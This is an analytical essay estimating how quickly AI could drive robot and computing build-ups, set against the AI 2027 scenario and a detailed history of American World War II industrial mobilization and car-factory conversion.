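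Others thought Todd was too cautious. One commenter guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, with AI directing every step and governments waiving red tape. The commenter started from the growth of aircraft production in the Second World War and made a large allowance for better planning. A skeptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Most of the disagreement is about how much AI can speed up factory construction and supply chains, which calculations based on the weight of cars cannot settle.

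### A Manhattan Project for computing power

A national AI project might be easier to build than a robot industry, because it would mainly gather equipment that companies are already buying. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated what the US government could do with spending on the scale of earlier national projects. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now, and spending on the Apollo program peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

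Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's chip sales and estimated that pooling the American share would give the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Overall, they estimate that a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and two years ahead of the previous trend.

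The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Earlier Epoch AI research found that power plants above 3 gigawatts take around five years to build, so Berg and Ho do not rely on new plants of that size. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could concentrate it in one place. It would use the Defense Production Act to move the project's orders ahead of others.

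Their alternative is to requisition power from existing plants near a large datacenter. Berg and Ho believe the Act allows this, but Congress let the Act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. In either case, the project takes its electricity from other customers or other datacenters. The estimate supports the claim that Washington could concentrate computing power quickly, but not that industry could produce electricity or chips much faster than planned.

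### What these models leave out

Binder's model is most useful for estimating the technical limit on industrial growth and identifying the slowest major sector. It assumes that AI and robots can do every job and that a planner coordinates the whole economy. Rapid growth does not depend entirely on full automation, however. In the AI Frontiers essay, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short.

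The planner never has to wait for a permit. In a later calculation, Binder shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by choosing production methods suited to cheap robot labor. His fastest cases remove all regulatory delay and reduce construction to the best times on record. They also exclude the waiting lists for products such as turbines and transformers, because a backlog is not part of production time. That is reasonable for long-run growth, but a government trying to mobilize would have to join the end of those waiting lists or displace other buyers.

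The model also omits learning, so new plants work as efficiently as established ones from the day they open. Kuznets's correction for inefficient new war plants shows how much this can matter. AI managers might learn faster or invent better methods, so the omission could bias the result in either direction.

None of these calculations includes bombing or blockade. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips when the government most wanted them. Binder's transition model holds net exports at their present level, so a country in it never loses a foreign supplier.

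A 71-sector model can also hide a shortage of one component, such as the high-precision gears in robot joints. One reader of Binder's series thought it would be difficult to double advanced chip production every year. Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the sector could expand early to make up for long lead times. But he had not studied the question in detail, and agreed that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck.

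Unlike Binder's model, *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, makes rapid investment more expensive. But it divides capital into only two categories, computing equipment and everything else, so it can't identify which industry would slow the others.

Few replies to Binder have been published so far. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a reader who wrote that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder does argue that competition would make one hard to prevent, since a state or country that banned the robots would lose the industry to a neighbor. He also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but a forecast of mobilization within months depends largely on whether such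 a delay occurs.

### How the results compare with *AI 2027*

Binder and *AI 2027* agree about the later stage. The scenario's self-sufficient zones double in about a year, which is within the range Binder gets from economy-wide input-output tables. These tables support that doubling time much better than the Tesla calculation does, because they cover the whole supply chain.

Binder's model and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* differ on how fast the build-up begins. In Binder's model, energy production cannot double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can, and the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. In the *AI 2027* ending, production is on course for a million robots a month within five months. If production then stayed at that rate, the total would reach 20 million after about two years. Part of the gap arises because the scenario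 defines robots more broadly, while Binder puts vehicles and factory machinery in other sectors.

Electricity would not prevent the scenario's first year of production. Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt, so 12 million robots would need 12 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's average demand. His central estimate is that running their AI would take about 5 gigawatts more, although the computing needed to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

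The size of the economy is not an obstacle either. With the round values used above, the toy model's autonomous sector would produce about 1.2 percent as much as the old economy after three months, which is two-thirds of the motor vehicle industry's present share of the economy. But in the toy model, new capital works immediately. With a half-year lag, a sector starting from nothing would produce nothing in those three months.

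Epoch AI estimated how fast the supply of humanoid robots could grow in the first years if ordinary human managers and engineers ran the expansion. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Much of the first year would go into building capacity. Epoch AI estimates that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, which is longer than *AI 2027* allows between the announcement of the special economic zones and production of nearly a million robots a month.

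## The United States from 1940 to 1943: from decision to peak output

American munitions output peaked in November 1943. That was 42 months after President Franklin Roosevelt asked for enough factories to build 50,000 planes a year, and 23 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. *AI 2027* takes this mobilization as its model and assumes that superintelligence could convert factories about five times faster. Whether better planning could save that much time depends on what caused the original delays.

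### Agencies and orders before Pearl Harbor

In August 1939 Roosevelt created the War Resources Board, a small group led by industrialists, to review the military's plan for running a wartime economy. The 18-page plan would have put a single administrator in charge. The board endorsed most of it and, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, reported that the country needed no new steel or aluminum capacity. The board was badly wrong about aluminum. American producers could make 300 million pounds a year in 1938, and the wartime expansion raised output to 2.3 billion.

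Roosevelt dissolved the board in November 1939. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American effort, Roosevelt doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan required. Organized labor and farm groups, which had no members on the board, also opposed it.

In May 1940, Germany attacked France and Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes. The number seemed unrealistically high, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). To organize production, Roosevelt revived an advisory commission that Congress had authorized in 1916. It had seven members, no chairman and no power over industry, and nobody told it which kinds of planes to plan for. But its staff helped devise a tax rule that encouraged companies to build munitions plants by letting them write off the cost over five years. Congress would not have paid for most of the factories itself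 at that time.

British and French orders had already begun to expand the aircraft industry. From March 1941 the Lend-Lease program let the United States supply its allies without immediate payment, which added to the demand on American war plants.

In January 1941 a new Office of Production Management took over the commission's work. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, ran it jointly with the union leader Sidney Hillman. In March the office required aluminum producers to fill defense orders first, and it later did the same for copper, steel and rubber. But it had little control over civilian production, and many manufacturers preferred their civilian customers. In August Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board under Donald Nelson, a Sears executive. Nelson gave Knudsen orders as head of the board, but he also worked under Knudsen at the Office of Production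 Management. That fall the board stopped nonessential construction and almost all civilian use of copper.

The government authorized defense spending much faster than factories produced weapons. By August 1941 it had authorized $48.1 billion since June 1940 but had paid only $6.3 billion on contracts, or 13 percent of that amount, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Defense* (1941). American plants made 1,460 military aircraft in July 1941, about a third of the monthly rate needed for 50,000 a year.

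Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, less than six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and made Donald Nelson its chairman. The Board could compel companies to accept war orders and could requisition property. Within three months, however, Nelson had agreed to let the Army and Navy keep placing contracts without the Board's approval. Disputes between agencies kept reaching the president until May 1943, when he set up the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, and gave it authority to settle them.

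Roosevelt could start rearmament within weeks of a shock, but he took 20 months to create an agency with broad powers over production and three years to appoint someone who could overrule the other agencies. By then munitions output was six months from its peak.

### Output by year

The munitions and construction figures come from the War Production Board. The economist John Kendrick's national security spending figures cover more than weapons. All dollar amounts are in 1943 prices.

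| Billions of dollars | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| War construction | – | 4.9 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| National security spending | 3.0 | 14.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| Security spending as share of GDP | 2.2% | 9.3% | 29.8% | 42.1% | 44.7% |

The United States produced more munitions in 1944 than in 1943 because output was still climbing through most of 1943 and then stayed near its peak. The annual rate was $63.6 billion in the first quarter of 1944 and $59.9 billion in the fourth.

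| Milestone | Months from May 1940 | Months from December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board created, January 1942 | 20 | 1 |
| Factory construction begins to fall, October 1942 | 29 | 10 |
| Munitions at 86 percent of maximum, July 1943 | 38 | 19 |
| Munitions peak, November 1943 | 42 | 23 |

The decision-to-output lag is better counted from May 1940, since the war industry was already partly built by Pearl Harbor.

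Spending on industrial construction rose from $0.6 billion in 1940 to $2.0 billion in 1941 and $3.8 billion in 1942, according to figures reproduced by Gropman. The government paid for a quarter of it in 1940 and 92 percent in 1942. Construction began to fall after the third quarter of 1942, about 13 months before munitions output peaked. Equipping the last plants, training their workers and raising output probably took up some of that time.

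Synthetic rubber shows how long it took to build an almost entirely new industry. American imports of natural rubber fell from 265,000 long tons in the last quarter of 1941 to 11,000 in the third quarter of 1942, after Japan cut off the main supply. Domestic plants made only 6,000 tons of synthetic rubber that quarter. Five quarters later they made 122,000, doubling output about every three and a half months. They reached 199,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944, comparable to prewar imports. The country got through the two and a half years after Pearl Harbor with rationing and a stockpile of 540,000 tons, about a year's normal consumption.

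### Why an A-1 rating came to mean little

A priority rating is a government mark on an order that obliges suppliers to fill it before unrated orders. In the early American system, agencies graded contracts A, B or C, with ten steps within each letter. A manufacturer had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on down the scale.

Officials risked blame if a contract they had rated low finished late, but they faced no penalty for rating a contract too high. Prime contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they tended to mark everything A-1, the top grade. A-1 soon covered far more work than industry could do at once. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the scale eventually stabilized because raw materials had become abundant.

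The underlying problem was that ratings ranked orders without reserving material for them. If a mill could roll 100 tons of steel a month and held A-1 orders for 150, the ratings did not determine which 50 tons to delay. Manufacturers had to fill orders of equal rank by date of receipt. The Navy could therefore receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed at once, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war agencies.

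The agencies also lacked basic information about what they needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real requirement was nearly a million tons.

### The feasibility dispute

In 1942 the government was trying to buy more than the country could make, so accurate ratings would not have helped much. In January the War Production Board added up the services' programs for the year and got a total of about $60 billion, against an estimated production limit of about $40 billion.

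Two economists at the War Production Board, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, led the argument for lower goals. Nathan chaired the Planning Committee and Kuznets headed its program analysis staff, according to the Board's introduction to the committee's minutes. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes their method as an analysis of national output and the labor force. Broadly, this kind of analysis estimates how much the available workers can produce, then subtracts what civilians and the rest of the economy must have to find the most that can go to war.

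Kuznets set out the problem in a memo in March 1942. On October 6 Nathan reported to the Board that the 1943 programs had reached $115 billion, about $45 billion too much. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, urged the Board to reject and suppress the findings. The Board accepted them, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's book on the dispute.

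Goals this far out of reach reduced output, although some officials valued high goals as an incentive. Procurement officers placed contracts wherever they could find a producer. Producers and their suppliers then hired workers and ordered machines, all competing for the same steel and machinists. Plants ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on hard ones, although a usable weapon required both. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because they had run out of materials.

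The Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May. It raised the figure to $40 billion in September, then cut it to $31 billion in November, which was close to what industry delivered that year.

The economists were also wrong, but by much less. Industry produced roughly $44 billion in 1942, about 10 percent more than their theoretical maximum. The services' January total was more than a third above actual output.

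### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board first tried to replace priority ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material every plant could buy. The Board made the plan compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors, but it had too few staff to run the plan, and the Army opposed the plan.

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, became a vice chairman of the Board in September 1942 and designed a replacement. His Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. It worked as follows:

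1. Each manufacturer listed the metal needed to make one unit of its product. Subcontractors sent their lists up to the prime contractor, which added its own needs.
2. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated what its programs required and sent the Board a request.
3. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply.
4. The Board's Requirements Committee divided the metal among the agencies, which had to cut their programs to fit.
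5. Each agency divided its share among its prime contractors. Every contractor received an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
6. Contractors passed part of their allotment to subcontractors along with their orders.
7. Metal mills filled the orders that carried allotment numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

Companies that sold standard products to many customers got their allotments directly from the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had 14 by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

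An allotment, unlike a priority rating, covered a definite quantity of metal, so the Board could limit the total. It still allotted somewhat more than it expected the mills to produce, possibly to keep pressure on them. The plan was also less centralized than the one it replaced, because agencies and contractors decided how to divide their own shares.

A ship's steel could still arrive on time while its valves or motors came late. In February 1943 the Board issued a separate order that let it approve and freeze delivery schedules for the scarcest components. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, had joined the Board to run scheduling.

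The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, began operating it in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing, and suggest that a shortage of experienced people explains the delay. Capable AI could probably have shortened those eight months greatly, since much of the work was collecting forms, checking them and reconciling the totals. The effect on munitions output would have been much smaller if the metal shortage was already ending.

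### Did central planning cause the surge?

Most of the rise in output came before the Controlled Materials Plan was compulsory, although historians have traditionally credited the plan with the surge of 1943. In an influential 1951 history, Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower".

Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the monthly data for sudden changes in growth. In their main test, they tried each month as a possible turning point and picked the one where the average monthly change in output shifted most clearly. This test can find only one turning point at a time, so they ran it on two overlapping periods and then checked the results with a method that allows several.

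In the tests, the trend in total munitions had two turning points, in January 1942 and December 1943. The index rose by 0.65 points a month before the first and 4.35 points a month between them, then fell by 0.77 points a month. Growth did not change significantly when the Board announced the plan, introduced it or made it compulsory. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up between those two turning points, and this happened in February 1943, before the plan was operating.

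Landon-Lane and Rockoff also estimated whether monthly growth was higher under the plan after allowing for unemployment. Their estimate implies that halving unemployment reduced monthly growth by nearly 6 percentage points, presumably because factories found it harder to hire. The plan appeared to add 1.2 points, but that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This second test is weak evidence against the plan, because only a few months separate the plan's introduction from the peak and the margin of error is wide. The result is consistent with the plan adding more than 6 points a month to growth or subtracting 4.

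Neither test rules out the possibility that, without the plan, shortages would have stopped the rise in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that a factory with trained workers and established suppliers can normally keep producing as long as orders continue. The use of the allotments supports them. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel they had received, and in the fourth quarter they issued aluminum allotments for only 88 percent of the expected supply. If metal had still been very scarce, contractors would probably have wanted every ton.

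The tests also cover only one plan, rather than central control in general. Growth accelerated just after Pearl Harbor, but Roosevelt created the War Production Board at about the same time, and the Board was about to stop civilian car production. The cuts to military programs in late 1942 also came during the rise and may have helped sustain it.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that profits coordinated much of the mobilization, which they compare to a gold rush. Corporate profits after tax rose by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1939 and 1942. The aluminum company Alcoa tripled production between 1941 and 1943, after government contracts offered it substantial profits at little risk. But the government was paying for the weapons and most of the new factories, so these profits depended heavily on public money.

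If the early delay was mostly the time needed to build capacity, as they suggest, a fivefold speed-up would have required faster construction, tooling and training as well as better allocation of materials.

### Building times for Liberty ships

Liberty ships were cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design. In July 1942 a yard took 105 days from laying the keel to delivering the ship. Less than a year later it took just over 50 days, and before the end of the war about 40. In the First World War, a ship two-thirds the size had taken ten months.

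Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that output per hour of labor in the Maritime Commission's yards fell at first, because new workers were still learning and few ships were finished. It began to rise steadily toward the end of 1942. Much of the gain came from long runs of the same design, which let the yards use standard templates to cut parts. Output per hour rose about 12 percent between the month the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory and the shipbuilding peak, so the plan could have contributed at most that much.

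The United States completed eight merchant ships in July 1941 and 208 in December 1943, a 26-fold increase. Cutting the building time from 105 days to 50 lets a yard deliver only about twice as many ships from the same berths, so the increase also required many more berths and workers. AI might let a yard build its first ship almost as efficiently as its hundredth, which would eliminate much of the learning period but not the time needed to build the yard.

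### Unusual advantages

The United States started with a large reserve of labor. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million people in 1940 to about 5 million at the end of 1941 and 670,000 in 1944. Almost all the war output came from growth in total output and cuts in civilian investment, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. In Kendrick's figures, annual security spending rose by $77 billion between 1940 and 1943 while GDP rose by $55 billion. Growth covered about 70 percent of the increase, and the rest of the economy shrank by 17 percent. A country that began near full employment would have to take a larger share from the civilian economy or find another source of labor, such as robots.

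Gropman argues there was no production miracle. Total industrial output rose 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 percent rise in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. Munitions output grew far faster because existing industry, above all the car makers, switched to war work and because the government paid for new plants.

Two oceans protected American plants, so managers did not have to move them or repair bomb damage, and could concentrate production at very large sites.

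The 18 months before Pearl Harbor also gave the country an advantage in plants and trained workers, which mattered more than the relatively few weapons produced in that time. From July 1940 to December 1941, American factories delivered planes with a total airframe weight of 95 million pounds. In 1944 alone, they delivered ten times as much.

Electricity was also unusually easy to supply. Generating capacity rose only 26 percent between 1939 and 1944, and in 1942 the government stopped work on all but the most urgent new power plants. Utilities pooled their power, and the country never had to ration electricity for lack of supply. The wartime record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the United States could build power plants for AI datacenters and robot factories.

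## Converting American car factories to war production

American car companies built large numbers of tanks and planes during World War II, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give this as the precedent for robot production. But new government-funded factories built about three-quarters of the companies' tanks and all of Ford's bombers. The old car plants mostly made trucks, jeeps, guns and parts.

### Old plants and new ones

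Carmakers employed about 516,000 people in 1940 and sold 3.7 million cars. According to Wanek, no carmaker had made military equipment before 1939. They made trucks, jeeps and small military items mostly in existing car plants, but generally needed new plants for ammunition. Tanks and aircraft required both existing and new plants, because car plants could make many of the parts but few had the huge reinforced buildings needed for final assembly. General Motors, however, converted several car plants in the eastern states to assemble small Navy planes.

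In October 1941, the car companies expected to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones. They were still making cars then, so the converted share probably rose in 1942. The split also partly reflected what the companies wanted. Early estimates of how much of the industry's plant could switch to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the carmakers' own were at the low end. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told a Senate committee that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate data. The committee noted that they changed their position only after they could no longer make cars, though Wanek found no direct evidence that they had deliberately misled anyone.

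The union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the car plants' machinery to build fighter planes, but executives at General Motors and Chrysler resisted. *Debate; Reuther Plan*, a wartime commentary, concedes that Reuther had no blueprint for converting the whole industry but says his plan was "more than anyone else had to offer in Detroit" in early 1941.

Monthly records in *Chrysler Shipments of War Products* show how much faster production grew when the new product resembled the old one.

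| Product | Where Chrysler made it | First month | Three months later | Peak month | Months from first to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarter-ton truck | Existing truck plant | 12 (April 1942) | 12,244 | 12,244 (July 1942) | 3 |
| Bofors anti-aircraft gun, single | Plymouth car division | 31 (February 1942) | 500 | 1,600 (December 1942) | 10 |
| Tank | New plant near Detroit | 7 (July 1941) | 152 | 896 (December 1942) | 17 |
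| B-29 bomber engine | New plant in Chicago | 15 (January 1944) | 136 | 1,697 (July 1945) | 18 |

The truck plant had shipped 6,590 smaller army trucks in March 1942, so this change was not much harder than switching to a new car model. The peaks depended on orders as well as capacity, but the difference between three months and 17 or 18 months is too large for orders alone to explain.

The same records give Chrysler's output by year:

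| Chrysler shipments | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-ton and three-quarter-ton four-wheel-drive trucks | 53,648 | 95,683 | 76,667 | 63,142 |
| Tanks | 729 | 5,056 | 6,612 | 5,586 |
| Bofors guns, single | 0 | 9,152 | 13,050 | 6,714 |
| B-29 engines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,053 |

Time reported that the car industry's war orders had reached $14 billion by mid-1942, equal to three years of peacetime production. The industry announced in 1943 that it had delivered $13 billion of war material, according to Unique Cars and Parts' *Car Spotters Guide USA 1943*. Its total for the war was about $29 billion.

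### Civilian cars until February 1942

American car sales rose from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, while the government was trying to rearm. Carmakers had only recently recovered from the Depression. Defense contracts would require them to buy machinery and factories that they might have no use for after the war, while cars were profitable immediately. But car production used materials that the weapons program needed, including 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939.

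Officials also hesitated to stop car production. They feared it would put people out of work before the defense plants could hire them, and they did not know how much steel or labor the military would eventually need.

On April 17, 1941, William Knudsen, who then ran defense production, proposed that carmakers cut output by 20 percent for six months from August. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler accepted a 21.5 percent cut and medium-sized companies 15 percent, while the smallest were exempt. These cuts were measured against the record output of the previous 12 months, so they had little effect on sales. A separate agency in charge of civilian supply thought they were too small and announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument, Knudsen ordered a 43 percent cut for the year from August 1941. Carmakers tried to build more cars before this cut took effect,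 and steel companies sped up deliveries to them despite growing shortages.

After Pearl Harbor, the government acted much faster. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the new War Production Board told carmakers to stop production once they had filled that month's quotas. Passenger car production ended on February 11 and civilian truck production on May 31, according to *1942*, a review of the industry's year. Americans had bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year from 1935 to 1941. They bought fewer than 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*. Passenger car production ended ten months after Knudsen's first proposal, but only two months after the attack.

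In the two months after the ban, the industry's defense work grew by 46 percent. By July 1942, about 95 percent of the industry was doing defense work. That percentage is a poor measure of how quickly the plants had converted. The government had banned most other work, so a plant with half its machines idle could still count as fully converted.

The Army's purchases are a better measure. War Department deliveries rose by 52 percent from the first quarter of 1942 to the second, the fastest quarterly growth of the war, according to Crawford and Cook's *Procurement* (1952). At that rate, they would double every five months. The ban on car production probably helped, but plants that the government had started in 1940 and 1941 were also reaching full production.

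### Waiting for machine tools

An empty car plant was of little use without the right equipment. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 machine tools for its aircraft engine plant in Chicago and had only three-quarters of them by late 1943. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines.

In 1940, about 200 companies made most American machine tools, and they averaged fewer than 100 employees. Many hesitated to expand because they could go bankrupt if defense orders stopped. As orders rose, delivery times reached six to 12 months.

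Poor planning added to the delay. Manufacturers usually ordered tools only after they had signed the final contract for the weapon, so the wait often began when they already needed the tools. Some companies also kept tools they weren't using while other plants lacked them.

The government's solution was to order tools before it knew which factories would need them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed factories and equipment, made its first large purchase, worth $235 million, in May 1941. Its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. The agency kept a pool of tools for contractors. Toolmakers could expand with less risk because they had a guaranteed buyer. The agency also paid for many of the new plants. Car companies' projects accounted for $767 million of the $1.53 billion in facilities it financed for the War Department.

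AI planners could have greatly shortened part of the wait for tools by predicting which ones each factory would need, ordering them months earlier and locating idle ones. But much of the wait was due to toolmakers having more orders than they could fill, and shortening that part required more toolmaking capacity.

### Designs that kept changing

Ford made 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber. These changes took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Putting a new gun turret in the nose in 1943 took another 53,000 hours of engineering and 208,000 hours of retooling.

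A plant with 10,000 people working 48 hours a week could do all the work for the first 372 changes in five days. The disruption was probably a bigger problem than the hours of labor, since each change could mean new drawings, new parts, new tools and a rearranged assembly line. Engineering was 14 percent of the recorded labor for the first set of changes and 20 percent for the turret. AI that did all the engineering instantly would still leave most of the work, unless it also reduced the number of changes or found designs that were easier to build.

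Ford limited the disruption from design changes by building B-24s in blocks. It made a fixed number of planes to one design while preparing the tools for the next, then introduced many changes together. The factory could keep running, but some planes were already out of date when they left it.

The military also often gave cost-plus contracts to companies that could not predict their costs, which made design changes less of a financial risk for them. After Pearl Harbor, the carmakers formed a council to share patents and production methods. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies were doing automotive defense work, many of them small suppliers. Carmakers had relied on outside companies from the start. *1941* (2013), a republished review of the car industry's year, covers a sample of 104 defense contracts in which 45 percent of the value went to outside companies.

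Manufacturers usually became much more efficient after the first deliveries. Crawford and Cook compared prices for different types of Army supplies from January 1942 to August 1945. Prices of medical supplies, which came largely from companies that had converted to new products, fell by nearly half as conversion costs dropped and volumes rose. Prices of transportation equipment, which came mainly from established manufacturers and needed few changes, fell by only about 5 percent. Price controls and renegotiated contracts make prices an imperfect measure of efficiency, but the difference suggests that efficiency improved far more at newly converted plants.

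### Tanks: production before and after Pearl Harbor

The United States had almost no tank industry before the war. The Army built only 35 tanks from 1920 to 1935, all with hand tools and to different designs. In 1940 it had 28 tanks ready for combat.

For tanks, the Army first turned to locomotive manufacturers, who were used to heavy machinery. Knudsen thought they could not build enough tanks and asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to take on the job. Knudsen and Keller decided to build a new plant because a tank line needed a very different layout from a car line, and because Knudsen did not yet want to take factories away from civilian production.

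The dates below are from Wanek and from Bos and Talbot's (2001) history of the plant, and the output figures are from Chrysler's records.

| Date | Detroit tank plant | Months since agreement |
|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | Chrysler agrees to build and run the plant | 0 |
| September 1940 | Construction begins | 1 |
| April 1941 | Chrysler dedicates the plant and shows its first tank | 8 |
| July 1941 | First seven tanks shipped | 11 |
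| December 1941 | 237 tanks in the month | 16 |
| December 1942 | 896 tanks in the month, the highest of the war | 28 |

The plant took only a single winter to build, but Chrysler needed another 20 months to reach its highest output, partly because it had to install about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, which hold parts in place during manufacture. Tank makers also had lower priority for machine tools than the Navy and the Army's air arm.

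Chrysler's first tank, the M3, was obsolete almost as soon as production began. The plant started making its replacement, the M4 Sherman, in July 1942, according to Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*. In Chrysler's records, shipments fell from 450 tanks in June to 405 in July and 200 in August, then recovered to 492 in September. TACOM (2014), an Army brochure, says the plant changed models "without slowing production by a single tank", but the shipments suggest otherwise. Something other than the new model may have contributed to the drop, but even a plant built for tanks seems to have lost some output when it switched models.

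National tank output repeatedly fell short of Roosevelt's goals. In 1941 he doubled the monthly goals to 2,000 medium tanks and 800 light tanks. Industry made 2,591 medium and 1,461 light tanks that whole year, a little over six weeks' production at those rates. In January 1942 he asked Congress for 45,000 tanks that year and 75,000 in 1943. Factories delivered 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943, which matches Crawford and Cook's rounded figures.

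The 1942 total was still six times that of 1941. Much of the later shortfall was deliberate. The Army cut its orders because it did not need so many tanks, although shortages of nickel, copper, aluminum and rubber also influenced the decision. Together, 16 plants could make 7,705 tanks a month by 1943, but output peaked at about 4,000. The Army closed four of the plants by the end of that year.

Shortages of parts could delay production even when the assembly plants were ready. Wanek reports that a shortage of steel tracks in November 1942 delayed the completion of more than 10,000 tanks. That number seems high given that the country made about 25,000 tanks that year, but an early light tank had 2,800 different parts, and a shortage of any one could stop the assembly line.

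### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the most famous example of a car company making aircraft. Edsel Ford and Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, started the project in spring 1941 and aimed to build one B-24 an hour, according to Baime.

| Approximate date | Milestone | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1941 | Construction begins | 0 |
| Fall 1942 | First complete bomber built by Ford | About a year and a half |
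| Spring 1944 | One bomber an hour | About three years |

Ford was building an existing aircraft and risked little of its own money. It had as much experience of mass production as any company in the world, but with cars, which were much simpler than bombers. It had to train a new workforce and design tools for a bomber that the military kept changing. Ford took about as long to get from its first bomber to one an hour as it had taken to get from the start of factory construction to the first bomber.

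Willow Run is a poor example of rapid conversion because Ford built a new plant for a new product, and most of the aircraft arrived long after the decision to make them. It is better evidence that carmakers' skills were useful in other industries, but that carmakers still needed tools, training and practice.

### Are robots more like trucks or tanks?

The fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027* would cut the Detroit tank plant's 28 months to five to six months, and Willow Run's three years to about seven months. If robots were as hard to introduce as tanks or bombers, AI would have to speed up the work slightly more than fivefold to meet the scenario's timetable of four or five months. If robots were as easy to introduce as a new army truck, carmakers could meet that timetable with much less help from AI.

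Robots would probably be easier for car factories to make than tanks were. A humanoid is small enough to assemble in an ordinary car plant. Many car factories already use industrial robots and computer-controlled machines that engineers can reprogram, whereas many wartime machine tools could make only one part. Robots and electric cars both use motors, batteries, cameras and wiring. Epoch AI found that the world already makes enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in robot production.

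The profit motive, which discouraged conversion in 1941, could encourage it after AGI. The factory owners in *AI 2027* expect huge profits from robots, so a government might not need to ban car production to get their cooperation.

A car plant's most expensive equipment may not be useful for making robots. Large presses stamp body panels and paint shops coat whole car bodies, while a humanoid needs many small joints assembled to fine tolerances. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision gear reducers, which car assembly plants don't make. A carmaker could clear the floor in weeks but might then have to wait for parts from its suppliers, many of them now abroad.

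Epoch AI's best American example of a modern conversion is Ford's plant in Louisville, which took eight to ten months to switch from gasoline to electric vehicles. That switch is more like Chrysler's change of truck models than a conversion to making robots, since the plant still makes vehicles. AI might shorten such a conversion by planning the new line and ordering its equipment before the old one stops.

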